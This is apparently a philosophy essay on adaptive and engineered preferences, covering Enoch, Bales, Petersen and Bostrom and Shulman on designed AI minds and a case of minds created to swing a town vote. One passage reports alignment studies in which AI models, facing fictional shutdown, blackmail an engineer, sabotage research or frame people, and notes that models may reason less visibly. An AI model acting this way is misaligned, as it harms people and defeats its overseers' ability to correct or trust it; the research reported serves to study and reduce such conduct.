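Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the usual examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Nussbaum's example of a child who gives up an impossible wish to fly like a bird supports him, since the child has adapted and nothing has gone wrong. So does the case of someone who starves herself because of a foolish diet book. She has not adapted to a shortage of food, but her doctor should be just as worried as if she had. The troubling cases seem to be troubling because they involve harm, ignorance or injustice.

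Adaptation may still be a sign of deprivation, as with the brick carrier who sees no point in training. But before officials discount anyone's preference, they should be able to say what is wrong with it besides its being adaptive.

Many disabled people say that they are satisfied with their lives and do not wish to be non-disabled, and non-disabled people often attribute this to adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes objects that this explanation assumes what it is supposed to show. To dismiss a deaf woman's contentment as adaptive, one must already believe that deafness is a misfortune, and her own testimony is some of the best evidence on that question.

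People's satisfaction with life may be genuine even when they have a condition they would rather not have. Enoch cites work by the philosopher Peter Railton on patients with a colostomy, a surgical opening through which the bowel empties into a bag. These patients are happier than they had expected to be, and those with permanent colostomies are happier than those with temporary ones. Although their happiness has adapted, they would still prefer to live without a colostomy. Since they freely admit what they are missing, self-deception is unlikely to explain their happiness.

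The wish to avoid disability can be suspect for similar reasons. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a patient who agrees to risky surgery because her illness would stop her from doing a certain kind of work. Films, schools and her parents have taught her that only productive lives are valuable and that only this work is productive. Her consent may not be fully effective, and a surgeon who operates may be acting wrongly. An official who looks for adaptation only among contented people would not question her decision.

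### Enoch on preferences shaped by injustice

The patient's values are sincere, and she may endorse them completely. Enoch would look at where they came from. On his account, a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in an appropriate way. Applying this test does not require a judgment about what makes a life good. If a woman went hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a place where nobody expects it of wives, Enoch would see no failure of autonomy. But if someone used unjust means to give a person better preferences, those preferences would not be fully autonomous. The fox's preference passes the test because nobody wronged him. It would fail if he had been entitled to the grapes and someone had put them out of his reach.

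The phrase "in an appropriate way" is difficult to make precise. Suppose a kidnapper keeps someone for years in a room with a piano and little else, and she comes to love playing it. She would not have this preference without the crime, but Enoch thinks it is still her own. He says the injustice is incidental to her love of the piano, whereas the hungry woman's preference responds to the injustice itself. He admits that he cannot make this distinction fully clear, yet an official who applied his test would have to draw it constantly.

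Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The more serious an injustice is and the more it shaped a preference, the less autonomous that preference is. A person can also make such a preference her own later, perhaps by understanding how she came to have it and endorsing it.

To work out the practical consequences, he separates two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty means having the last word about one's own life, and non-alienation means living by one's own deep commitments. If nobody interferes, the hungry woman has the last word about what she eats, but she is living by commitments that injustice has given her. Letting people live by their own values is one of the main reasons for leaving them alone, and in her case that reason is weak or absent. *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) describes this as a loss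 of the usual protection against interference.

Enoch insists that losing this protection is not itself a reason for anyone to interfere. He gives the example of a friend who wants help with a somewhat unwise project. You have a reason to help because the project is his. That reason is weaker if he has the project only because of an injustice done to him, but this does not mean you should stop him. Interference also often fails or does harm, and it would still take the final decision away from the woman.

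He has two replies to the charge that his conclusion adds insult to injury. The first is that the fault lies in the woman's circumstances and in the people who created them, so the conclusion implies nothing about her capacity to act or her moral responsibility. The second is that philosophers who reach the conclusion among themselves have not announced it to her. The first reply is reasonable, but the second is of little use to an official, because a filter applies the conclusion whether or not anybody announces it.

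Enoch avoids judging what makes a life good, but he has to judge what is unjust, which can be equally controversial. Mormons and their critics, for example, disagree about whether a Mormon upbringing wrongs girls. On a broad enough view of injustice, very few people have fully autonomous preferences, which Enoch finds sad but plausible. This would be a serious problem for a filter on preferences, because an official with grounds for discounting almost everyone's preferences could choose whose to discount.

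### When discounting is acceptable

The positions differ both in what they examine and in how far they let an official go.

| | What decides whether a preference is suspect | What this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Goodin | Cause: pressures that distort judgment | Anything from public services to legal compulsion |
| Bruckner | Endorsement: the person rejects it on reflection | Reduced weight for what she rejects, none for what she endorses |
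| Khader | Content, cause and likely endorsement: it conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions and would probably not survive better ones | Disbelief and new options, worked out with the person |
| Terlazzo | Endorsement: she would probably not keep it after reflecting in better circumstances | Disbelief and new options, until she has had the chance to reflect |
| Dorsey | Some fault other than adaptation | Nothing on the ground of adaptation alone |
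| Barnes | Independent evidence, not an assumption that disability is bad | No disbelief merely because a disabled person is content |
| Enoch | Cause: injustice towards the person | Reduced weight; coercion only if there is a separate reason for it |

Most of these writers could accept some discounting under the following conditions.

1. The official has found out what the person was choosing between. If she took the best of several bad options, there is no adaptive preference to discount. Enoch adds that finding out may itself be wrong if it means prying into someone's marriage.
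2. The official has evidence of deprivation or injustice that affected this preference, and is not relying only on his own dislike of it.
3. The person can answer back. If she has better options, understands how she came to want what she wants, and still wants it, the discount ends.
4. The official uses the mildest response that would help, and justifies any coercion separately.

Goodin's argument would allow more than the last condition does. The others still disagree about a woman who endorses her hunger while the conditions that produced it continue. Bruckner would give her preference full weight now, Terlazzo would want to know what she thinks once her circumstances improve, and Enoch would ask whether injustice had also shaped her endorsement. The clinic can offer her meals without settling this disagreement, because she remains free to refuse them.

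## What makes a preference engineered

An engineered preference is one that another agent deliberately gave to a mind, either by changing the mind or by creating it that way. Jayamma's contentment with her wages at the kiln was not engineered, because it grew out of her circumstances and nobody set out to produce it, even if it suited her employer. Elster distinguished adaptation, which begins within the person, from deliberate manipulation by others. Engineered preferences differ a good deal, and three questions help to sort them.

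1. Did the designer change an existing mind, or create a new mind that already had the preference?
2. Did the designer want to benefit the mind, to use it, or to move a collective decision?
3. Does the mind endorse the preference once it has it?

A preference is strategically engineered if the designer installed it to change the result of an aggregation. The fifty minds that B's supporters create before the vote between A and B have such preferences. Someone could also strategically engineer the preferences of existing voters, who might or might not endorse the change.

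### Changed minds and created minds

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) retells a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth works less hard but is thriving in her own way. The dean strongly disapproves of Beth's work habits, so he hypnotises her until her psychology matches Ann's in the relevant respects. The two women now want the same things, and if Ann endorses her own diligence, so does Beth. Yet it seems natural to say that Ann is autonomous and that the dean has badly damaged Beth's autonomy. Since their preferences are now the same, the difference must lie in how they acquired them.

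The dean overrode what Beth already cared about. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a similar case, adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon them all and want only to read about science, and he would be happier for the rest of his life. Suppose his lifetime well-being would be 80 without the pill and 90 with it. If well-being is all that matters, the pill is better for him even if he hates the idea. The essay rejects this conclusion because the desires that would provide the extra ten points exist only if he takes the pill, and he has no reason now to care about them. On its view, we should satisfy the preferences people have but be neutral about creating new preferences that would be satisfied.

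A being that does not exist yet has no attachments to lose, so this objection does not apply to creating one. The usual example of creation is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the state breeds a caste, the Deltas, for menial work. The state also shows Delta babies flowers and then gives them electric shocks, so that they will grow up hating nature and spend their time in factories. The example therefore mixes creation with changing an existing being, since the shocks come after birth, to babies who might otherwise have liked flowers.

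AI systems may be mixed cases too. Developers typically train a model in stages, and Bales notes that if the model has desires that change from one stage to the next, it might have undergone something like brainwashing. Such a model would resemble Beth more than a newborn.

Endorsement is the easiest of the three answers for a designer to arrange. Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, wants above all to serve a child called Josie. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Safety and Alignment*, describes her as wholeheartedly accepting that her makers designed her this way. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that on some theories a preference counts only if its holder endorses it, or only if it comes with suitable feelings such as joy and stress. A designer could probably supply both the endorsement and the feelings,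 even for a preference as odd as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist.

Human beings might be harder to design so neatly. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a child whose parents engineered her to be devoted to them. Her deeper inclinations might conflict with that devotion, and she might sacrifice too much because she felt terribly guilty about disappointing them.

| | Changed or created | Designer's aim | Endorsed afterwards |
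|---|---|---|---|
| Beth | Changed | To improve the department's scholarship | Yes, if Ann endorses hers |
| Man forced to take the pill | Changed | To benefit him | Yes |
| Deltas | Both | To use them | Yes, if the conditioning works |
| Klara | Created | To use her | Yes |
| Devoted child | Created | To secure her devotion | Perhaps only in part |
| Fifty supporters of B | Created | To win a vote | Yes, if the designer is careful |

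If a mind rejects a preference that somebody gave it, that is good evidence that something went wrong. Endorsement is much weaker evidence that nothing did, because it may have been designed along with the preference.

### Bales on willing servants

Bales asks what is wrong with creating a servant like Klara without the familiar evils of slavery. His imaginary AI servant is about as intelligent as a human, enjoys its work and never has to do anything immoral. Nobody forces it to stay. It has always wanted to serve, and it has no desires unrelated to serving.

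He assumes that such an AI would have moral status, meaning that it would matter to some extent for its own sake, but he defends this only as a possibility. Prominent theories hold that consciousness arises from certain kinds of information processing, which a machine might be able to carry out, and many philosophers think that consciousness is enough for moral status. The whole debate about designed servants depends on this assumption. If the fifty new supporters of B had no moral status, nobody would wrong them by throwing their ballots away.

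Bales also assumes that autonomy, which he understands as appropriate self-government, depends partly on a person's relations to others and partly on the person's history. A slave's lack of autonomy, for example, consists partly in the slaveholder's relation to the slave, and the case of Ann and Beth suggests that history matters. He admits that both assumptions are controversial and does not claim to settle whether they are true.

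Given these assumptions, Bales argues that willing servitude impairs autonomy in two ways. The first is that all the servant's desires derive from somebody else's. It vacuums because a human wants a clean room, and it cooks because a human wants to eat. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Her servility seems to impair her autonomy even though she has some desires of her own, which the servant does not. In Bales's view, a being that takes all its reasons from another's wishes lacks self-respect, because it does not respond properly to the value of its own agency.

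The second impairment comes from the servant's origin. It has its desires because they suit its maker. But everyone's desires have outside causes, so Bales has to say which causes are a problem. He considers two accounts.

- **Compulsion.** On Mele's account, as Bales interprets it, an influence is illegitimate if it leaves someone practically unable to shed a desire. People may be born with desires of this kind, for food and warmth, but they also have many others. The servant has nothing to set against its desire to serve.
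- **Disrespect.** On the account Bales prefers, an influence is illegitimate if it shows a lack of respect for the person's agency. Only an agent can show disrespect, so physics and evolution do not threaten anybody's autonomy. A maker who points a mind's whole agency at the maker's own wishes does show disrespect.

Bales does not think a desire is suspect merely because it has an external cause, or even because another agent chose it. The philosopher Maciej Musiał had argued that intentional selection is enough to make a desire suspect, but Bales doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if he learned that a god had designed him. He suspects that a created being can be autonomous if its maker chose its goals with its flourishing in mind and left it considerable freedom in how to pursue them.

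Bales's argument applies only in part to the fifty supporters of B. Their desires are not servile if they want B for its own sake rather than because their makers want it. But their makers gave them the desire to serve the makers' own interests, and Bales thinks this impairs autonomy whatever the desire is for. The impairment may still be slight if each of the fifty has friends, ambitions and many other wishes, because the preference for B would then be a small part of a mostly autonomous life.

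### Petersen's duplicates and Chomanski's professors

In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen defends creating willing servants. He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can make an artificial person with almost any inborn desires at the push of a button. Some buttons produce people who love mathematics or dislike tobacco. Others produce people who love helping everybody, looking after one family's children, or doing laundry. Petersen finds it surprisingly hard to say where pressing the buttons becomes wrong.

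1. In the distant future, natural selection might produce humans who are indifferent to tobacco and have a much stronger love of art and science than people have now. They would be as free as we are.
2. The machine could make an exact molecular duplicate of one of these people today.
3. It would be very odd if two people who were exactly alike differed in freedom only because of how they came into existence.
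4. The designed person is therefore as free as the evolved one.

Ann and Beth are also alike in the respects that matter, yet Mele's case suggests that they differ in autonomy. Petersen can reply by distinguishing creation from brainwashing, which he suspects people who object to designed minds are confusing. The dean overrode desires that Beth already had, whereas the duplicate never had any other desires. Petersen can therefore accept that Beth has lost autonomy and still deny that the duplicate lacks it.

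He and Bales disagree about whether history can impair autonomy when there was no earlier self to override. Bales thinks it can, because a maker may disrespect a mind in the act of creating it. This is a persuasive criticism of the maker, but it is less clear what it shows about the mind, since the evolved person and the duplicate could live identical lives without either ever discovering which of them was designed.

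Petersen also doubts that creating a servant wrongs it. Pressing the button for a sculptor would have created somebody else, so the launderer has not missed a better life. Bales answers that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. For example, a husband may wrong his wife by changing her restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. They act wrongly even if the child's life is better than no life.

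Bales's answer is convincing, but it covers only the creation of AI servants, and he says explicitly that he is not discussing how to treat those that already exist. Kavka's case shows why this limit matters. That the couple acted wrongly gives nobody a reason to count the child's wishes for less, and if anything the child is owed more.

Petersen's view of how we should treat designed minds after creating them implies that a designed desire creates obligations for as long as the mind has it. If nudity came into fashion and the laundry ran out, he thinks we would have to give the launderers some unnecessarily dirty clothes. He also thinks that if one of them reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, it would be wrong to make it keep washing. He is not sure that he is right about creating such minds, though, and admits to feeling that something is "ethically fishy".

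In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, Chomanski (2023) only partly agrees with Petersen. He has argued elsewhere that makers of such servants show the vice of manipulativeness, and he accepts that making them may be immoral. But he thinks the criminal law should generally allow it, with a possible exception for extremely servile beings. He compares three ways a professor might turn a student into his intellectual heir.

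- He gives misleading career advice to a student who trusts him completely.
- He slips a mind-control pill into her water.
- He finds a first-year student with no career plans and gradually instils a love of philosophy in her.

Chomanski considers the pill much worse than the advice because it overrides abilities and values that the student developed independently of the professor. The makers of a new mind cannot do this, because the mind has no abilities or values to override before they program it. So he thinks their conduct is closer to the professor's treatment of the first-year student, which is wrong but does not justify locking the professor up.

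The comparison supports Petersen's distinction between creation and brainwashing. It does not settle whether a society must count the preferences that designers installed, because leaving a preference out of a total punishes nobody. For example, whether to count a student's vote for more philosophy funding is a separate question from what sentence the professor should receive.

### Consent and equal status

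In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that designing AIs to have specific motivations is "not generally wrong", although particular ways of doing it may be. Their 2020 essay gives a reason. Parents can defer to a default by leaving a child's inclinations to nature, but programmers may not have one. They have to train a system on some objective, so it seems reasonable to choose one with better consequences.

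They are more cautious about consent. They say nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it. But consent does not reliably protect an AI if somebody engineered that consent, or if one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. They also want any AI that can judge its own existence to be likely to approve of it, but they oppose creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. They think designers should aim for a mind's endorsement, but that endorsement does not excuse treating the mind badly.

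Their 2020 essay also considers a use of engineered consent that would benefit humans. Digital minds might one day vastly outnumber people and outvote them. One safeguard would be to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve human rights and property. Shulman and Bostrom think the outcome could be defensible as a compromise, but they leave open whether engineering the minds' preferences to secure it is objectionable. These preferences are strategically engineered by the definition above, because the designers install them to settle future collective decisions. A rule that discounted all such preferences would discount those of these digital minds as well as those of the fifty supporters of B.

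The proposal that matters most for a filter is what Bostrom and Shulman call the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, where ontogeny means the way a being came to exist:

Beings that function in the same way and have the same experiences are equal in moral status, whatever brought each of them into being.

Suppose two digital minds are alike in everything they can do and feel, and want B equally. A campaigner built one to win the vote. Researchers who had never heard of the vote built the other, which happens to want B. If a filter gives the first mind a weight of 0.4 and the second a weight of 1, the only basis for the difference is their origin. If the weight is meant to measure how much each mind matters, the filter violates the principle.

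Anyone who wants to filter by origin therefore needs a reason that does not depend on moral status. Bostrom and Shulman allow for such a reason, because they say beings of equal status need not be treated the same in every respect. A doctor may give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient who will benefit more from it, and parents may owe more to their own child than to a stranger's. They also say practical reasons can justify different legal treatment, such as a limit on the political power of illegally mass-produced minds.

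A being might ask for two things. One is a welfare claim, that others take its good and its suffering into account. The other is a say over the target, meaning a share in deciding which values a collective decision or an AI system will serve. Equal moral status directly supports equal consideration of similar welfare claims, but it may or may not also require an equal say. Lowering a mind's weight across the board reduces both, so the campaigner's creation would count for less even when it was in pain. Deleting only its preference between A and B would leave the rest of its welfare claim intact.

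The principle is also compatible with Bales's view, since two minds can have equal status and unequal autonomy. Bostrom and Shulman mention that the philosopher Shelly Kagan's theory might allow an exception to the principle. Kagan holds that severely cognitively disabled humans have a higher moral status than animals with similar abilities, because the process that created them could easily have produced a human with typical abilities. This exception raises the status of some beings because of their origin, but it gives no obvious reason to lower the status of a mind that somebody designed for a vote.

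### How well developers can install preferences

In the philosophers' examples, a designer gets exactly the mind they wanted, but current AI training is less precise. The best evidence of this comes from attempts to give AI models good values. That evidence is about how the models behave, so it doesn't settle whether they have preferences in any morally important sense.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model that is about to be shut down discovers an engineer's affair and can blackmail him. In others, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in very similar situations. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples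 also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and adding more examples lowered it to about 1 per cent.

Another method worked as well with about one twenty-eighth of the training data. The model was trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, whereas in the tests it faced the dilemma itself. This model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour than models trained on cases like the test. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

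The results show that developers can change a model's behaviour in situations that the training never covered, but also that a model that has learned the wrong lesson may pass the test it trained on and still misbehave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests that the models had not fully adopted the character. The researchers do not fully understand why some methods work better than others and cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests missed.

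Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers may learn less about a model's aims from what it writes.

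Training seems to work better on narrow traits that are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent trained its target model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods substantially reduced the faults, and the improvements carried over to a new benchmark, longer conversations and models up to 4.7 times as large.

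A developer who wants an AI to be honest needs the trait to hold in situations nobody has foreseen, but a strategic engineer who wants to win one vote needs the AI to answer "B" only once, which is about as narrow and measurable as a trait can be. An AI that votes "B" but shows no other sign of caring about B may not prefer B at all. An official could then reject its ballot as poor evidence of what it wants, without discounting any genuine preference.

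It is also uncertain when there will be minds whose preferences need counting. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, forecasting, philosophy and related fields. The survey defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those with at least roughly a human capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible in principle. The median chance that one would be created was 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Assuming that the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who already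 considered the subject important.

The respondents disagreed about whether developers would create digital minds on purpose or as a by-product of other work. In either case, they could engineer the minds' preferences. A company that trains an assistant to enjoy being helpful has deliberately given it that preference, even if nobody there believes it has a mind.

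## Whether either precedent covers engineered preferences

The fifty minds that B's supporters created are a hard case for both kinds of filter if the designers did their work well. Suppose a town must either keep a meadow (A) or build a concert hall on it (B). Sixty of the hundred residents want the meadow and forty want the hall. Mira, one of the fifty new minds, runs on a computer and would hear the concerts through microphones. She loves live music and is glad that she loves it. She understands both plans, bears nobody any ill will, and has friends and other interests. Her makers gave her the love of music to win the vote.

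Hardly anyone has considered how to treat such a mind. Baum (2024) points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that work on AI systems that would follow society's combined values has mostly taken those values as given. The exceptions Baum found are a brief passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on engineering preferences and another by the philosopher Iason Gabriel on poor people who have adapted to wanting less. The philosophers who defended filters were thinking of human beings, so most of the verdicts below extend their arguments to a case they did not discuss.

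### A harmless want

Harsanyi's argument from goodwill gives no reason to ignore Mira. Goodwill towards her is a reason to help her hear concerts, just as it would be for a human music lover. Harsanyi excludes the hostile part of a personality from social utility, but Mira's has no hostile part, even though her makers were cunning and may even have despised the people who want the meadow. Chang's test, whether a preference shows unequal concern for people, also gives no reason to ignore her.

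An official might try a rule that some economists apply to crime. Chang cites George Stigler's suggestion that when society has branded the utility from a crime illicit, the offender's gain is not a gain to society. If creating minds to win a vote were a crime, this rule would justify ignoring any pleasure the makers took in their success, but it would not justify ignoring Mira, since she has committed no crime.

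Stricter tests of a preference's content do not help much either. Shulman and Bostrom note that some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. An ordinary preference, such as a love of music, would pass this test. People also commonly accept that sensory pleasure, love, knowledge and achievement contribute to well-being, and designers could give digital minds close equivalents that virtual reality would satisfy with few resources. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that such requirements are unlikely to prevent the creation of minds whose preferences are strong, acceptable and very easy to satisfy.

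Dworkin's filter on external preferences would have worked if the makers had simply given each mind a wish that the forty should get their hall. An official could then have left that wish out of the count, and the meadow would have won by 60 to 40. But a designer who knows the rule can write a preference that the filter does not exclude.

| What the designer makes the mind want | Kind of preference | What the official does |
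|---|---|---|
| The hall's supporters should win | External | Ignores it |
| People in this town should live among music | External and moral | Ignores it |
| I like knowing that the town has a hall | Personal only if "goods" include such satisfactions | Depends on the definition |
| I enjoy the concerts in the hall | Personal | Counts it |

All four lead to a vote for the hall. The official could test for a disguised external preference by offering Mira a substitute, such as excellent concerts in the next town. If she still insists on the hall, she may care about more than her own enjoyment. But the makers could have given her a taste for this hall's particular sound, and human enthusiasts have tastes like that too.

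Mira's taste does favour one group of residents. Chang quotes a remark by Kaplow and Shavell that a preference for music gives an advantage to people born with musical talent. He would still count such a preference, because the advantage is incidental to what the music lover wants. Mira's makers intended the advantage to the hall's supporters, but it is incidental to what Mira wants, and Dworkin's filter applies to her preference, not her makers'. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker proposed a narrower filter, which would exclude external preferences only when they deny the equal worth of persons. It would allow even the wish that the hall's supporters should win.

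Dworkin's filter does force the makers to create minds that would enjoy the hall rather than minds that merely support it. This makes the official's position harder, because the new minds then have a real interest in the result.

### Standards that the designer also set

Three of Goodin's five grounds depend on a conflict between a person's choices and preferences, or among the preferences themselves. Mira's designers took care to leave no such conflict. Her vote matches what she wants, and unlike the smoker who would like to lose his craving, she approves of wanting it.

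Careless designers might leave a conflict between Mira's preferences. Suppose they copied the mind of a bird lover and added a love of music. Mira would then want the hall but also want to protect the skylarks that nest in the meadow. An official could cite this conflict as a reason to doubt her vote. But she could become consistent by caring less about birds, so the official would face the same problem as with the driver who dislikes seat belts. More careful designers would have removed the love of birds first, leaving no such conflict to cite.

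Someone could also tell Mira why she exists. Harsanyi suggested, in a book that Chang quotes, that we may correct a person's utility function if they would approve once they knew their preferences might rest on factual mistakes. If Mira were horrified to learn of her makers' plan and asked the town to disregard her love of music, an official could do so with her approval. Asking her is easy and might expose some engineered preferences. But her makers could foresee the question, and Mira might answer that she did not choose her origin, that she loves music all the same, and that human parents have children for odd reasons too. Loving music is also not a factual mistake, which is what Harsanyi's proposal addresses.

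Baum describes a similar difficulty for whole societies. The designers of an AI system that follows society's values must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They cannot leave these decisions to society's combined values, because the decisions determine what the combined values are. Likewise, Mira's wishes about her own preferences cannot serve as an independent check on the design, because the designers wrote those wishes too.

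A more promising approach is to examine the conditions under which someone holds a preference. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying preferences becomes a fragile standard once AI systems help produce the preferences they observe. For example, a platform may learn which emotions keep people engaged, or an AI assistant may pursue a person's stated goal while gradually making it harder for them to change that goal. It would therefore also consider whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can change their goals, and help govern the systems that shape their choices.

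The ability to revise one's ends is the most useful of these conditions in Mira's case. If her makers had made it impossible for any experience to weaken her love of music, an inspector might discover that restriction even though Mira approved of it. But the makers need her to want the hall only until the vote, so they can leave her free to change her mind and count on her not doing so before then.

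### A truce between the makers

The two sides in the town could agree to a truce like the one between Goodin's churchgoing neighbours. If the hall's supporters create fifty minds and the meadow's supporters respond with fifty of their own, the meadow still wins, by 110 to 90, and both sides have paid for fifty minds. They would do better to agree that neither will create voters, or that minds created for a vote cannot vote in it.

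Such a bargain requires both sides to have roughly equal means. If only the hall's supporters can create minds, they have no reason to accept a truce.

The bargain also leaves Mira out, because a rule that cancels her vote on the hall gives her nothing in return on that question. Goodin allows the agreement to be hypothetical, so one can ask whether she would accept it. She might well accept a rule about minds created later, since a hundred new meadow lovers would outvote her side, but she has much less reason to accept a rule that applies to herself. The bargain therefore supports a ban on creating voters better than it supports ignoring existing ones.

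### Counting the maker twice

Goodin's remaining ground is the purpose of adding up preferences. He did not apply it to created minds, but it suggests the following argument.

1. The town adds up preferences in order to give each resident an equal share in the decision.
2. The hall's supporters chose Mira's preference between the hall and the meadow, and they chose it because it was theirs.
3. If the town counts her preference, their wish enters the total once through their own votes and again through hers.
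4. The hall's supporters then have more than an equal share, so the town should leave her preference out.

With fifty new minds, the forty people who want the hall have ninety votes, or 2.25 each, while everyone who wants the meadow still has one vote.

Hart's reply to Dworkin, that leaving out a preference is undercounting, also applies here. Baker made the same objection to Dworkin and called ignoring an external preference "half counting". Mira has one preference about the hall, and the sum includes it once. The objection is stronger in her case because her preference is about how she spends her own evenings, so it isn't external. The town would be ignoring a wish that it would have counted in full in an identical mind with a different origin.

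How far this reply succeeds depends on what the total is for. If the town wants to know how well off everyone will be, the reply is right, because ninety separate minds would enjoy the hall and no one's enjoyment is counted twice. But if the total also settles how much control each person has over the decision, anyone who can add voters at will has more control than someone who cannot, even though each voter has only one vote. The argument therefore applies to Mira's say over the target, not to her welfare claim. Harsanyi's average uses one number for both purposes, which makes them easy to confuse.

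Even as an argument about control, it depends on the second premise, which is not always true. A firm whose owners prefer the meadow might create the minds for a fee. Counting Mira would then give extra influence to the customers, not the makers. If the customer were a foreign government, it would gain influence when it should have none.

The premise fits best when a mind wants whatever its makers want, as Bales's willing servant does. Such a mind's vote repeats its makers' votes, and Dworkin's filter would probably exclude it too. But if Mira's makers changed sides the day before the vote, she would still love music and would vote against them. Human voters also often defer to others, and few people would cancel the vote of a wife who always deferred to her husband.

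Baum proposes three standards for judging when it is bad to manipulate a collective decision. Manipulation may be bad because it is opposed under the society's existing procedure, because it worsens the rules about who counts and how, or because it is wrong under an independent ethical theory.

Under the first standard, the verdict on Mira's creation depends on when the town votes. The original hundred would presumably forbid the plan by 60 to 40 beforehand, but all 150 might approve it by 90 to 60 afterwards. Under the second standard, her creation is neutral if the rules already count every mind in the town. Baum notes that killing one's opponents would also be neutral by this standard where the rules count only living adults. The remaining option is an independent theory. The argument about counting makers twice relies on one, because the town cannot learn what a fair share is by counting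 votes.

Under Moret's proposal, the vote in effect takes place before an AI creates new minds, because he expects the beings it already consults to foresee that those minds will influence later decisions. The original hundred could then decline to create Mira, but they could not exclude her if somebody else created her.

### Manipulation and adaptation

Mira wants the hall because somebody decided that she would, not because her options were limited. The meadow is equally available.

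In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Elster distinguished manipulation of this kind from adaptation. He also doubted that rulers could produce suitable wants on purpose. That doubt applies less to designers who build a mind from nothing, although current training methods are far from exact.

Elster does distrust manipulated wants. He writes that if someone conditions people to lose the desires they cannot satisfy, their remaining wants are not fully autonomous. An engineered preference might therefore share a fault with an adaptive one. But Elster's practical tests detect only adaptation, and Mira passes them. She is free to support the meadow and knows it, and her ranking would not reverse if the council withdrew one of the plans. Elster also mentions a policy of experiment, which would let people try unfamiliar alternatives without commitment. Mira could spend a month watching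 the meadow and a month listening to concerts, and she would probably still choose the concerts.

Remedies for adaptation usually assume that there is something to restore. Suppose the hall's supporters had hypnotised eleven of the sixty meadow lovers instead of creating new people. The hall would win by 51 to 49. An official who found out could count those eleven as supporters of the meadow, because they wanted the meadow before anyone interfered. The case for discounting is therefore much stronger when the designer changed an existing mind. Mira has no earlier preferences to restore, and nobody frustrated a wish of hers.

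Asking what she would want in better circumstances, as Terlazzo and Khader might, does not help either. Her circumstances are already good, and she would probably give the same answer if she had more options. Imagining her with different makers also does not help, because they would have made somebody else.

Enoch's account comes closer to covering her, because its test is whether injustice towards a person shaped the preference. Bales gives a reason to think it did. He argues that makers who design a mind for their own purposes disrespect its agency. Proving that the town really needs a concert hall would not excuse them, because Bales objects even to creating beings who want only to do good, whom he calls "mere hammers in the hands of morality". He would not accept a servant's happiness as an excuse either, and suggests that making a being happy about its servitude may be a further harm,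 because happiness is an unfitting response to impaired autonomy.

But Mira has many other interests, so any loss of autonomy may be slight. Bales's argument is also about creating minds like hers, not how to treat them afterwards. Petersen would probably deny that anyone had wronged her.

### Who gains from the discount

Even if an injustice did shape Mira's preference, discounting that preference would not help her the way discounting helped the brick carrier, who got the training place because an official distrusted her low figure. If an official counts Mira's preference for the hall at a tenth of its strength, her claim falls from 1 to 0.1, and nobody offers her anything better. The sixty people who want the meadow benefit instead.

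In this respect the discount is more like the exclusion of malice, which also reduces the holder's claim for the benefit of others. But a sadist's victims can object to what he wants, while the sixty cannot reasonably object to Mira's wish to hear music. They can object to what her makers did, yet the discount reduces her claim and leaves the makers' votes at full value. If the makers also wronged her by creating her for their own ends, the discount penalizes her for a wrong of which she is a victim.

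Neither precedent justifies a discount on engineered preferences. Writers on adaptive preferences examine a person's history mainly to find out whether that person should have more. Harsanyi and Dworkin are willing to give people less, but only because of what those people want. To give Mira less because of her history, an official would have to show that the sixty have a claim to protection from her makers, and that ignoring her is an acceptable way to protect them.

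### Minds made to accept deprivation

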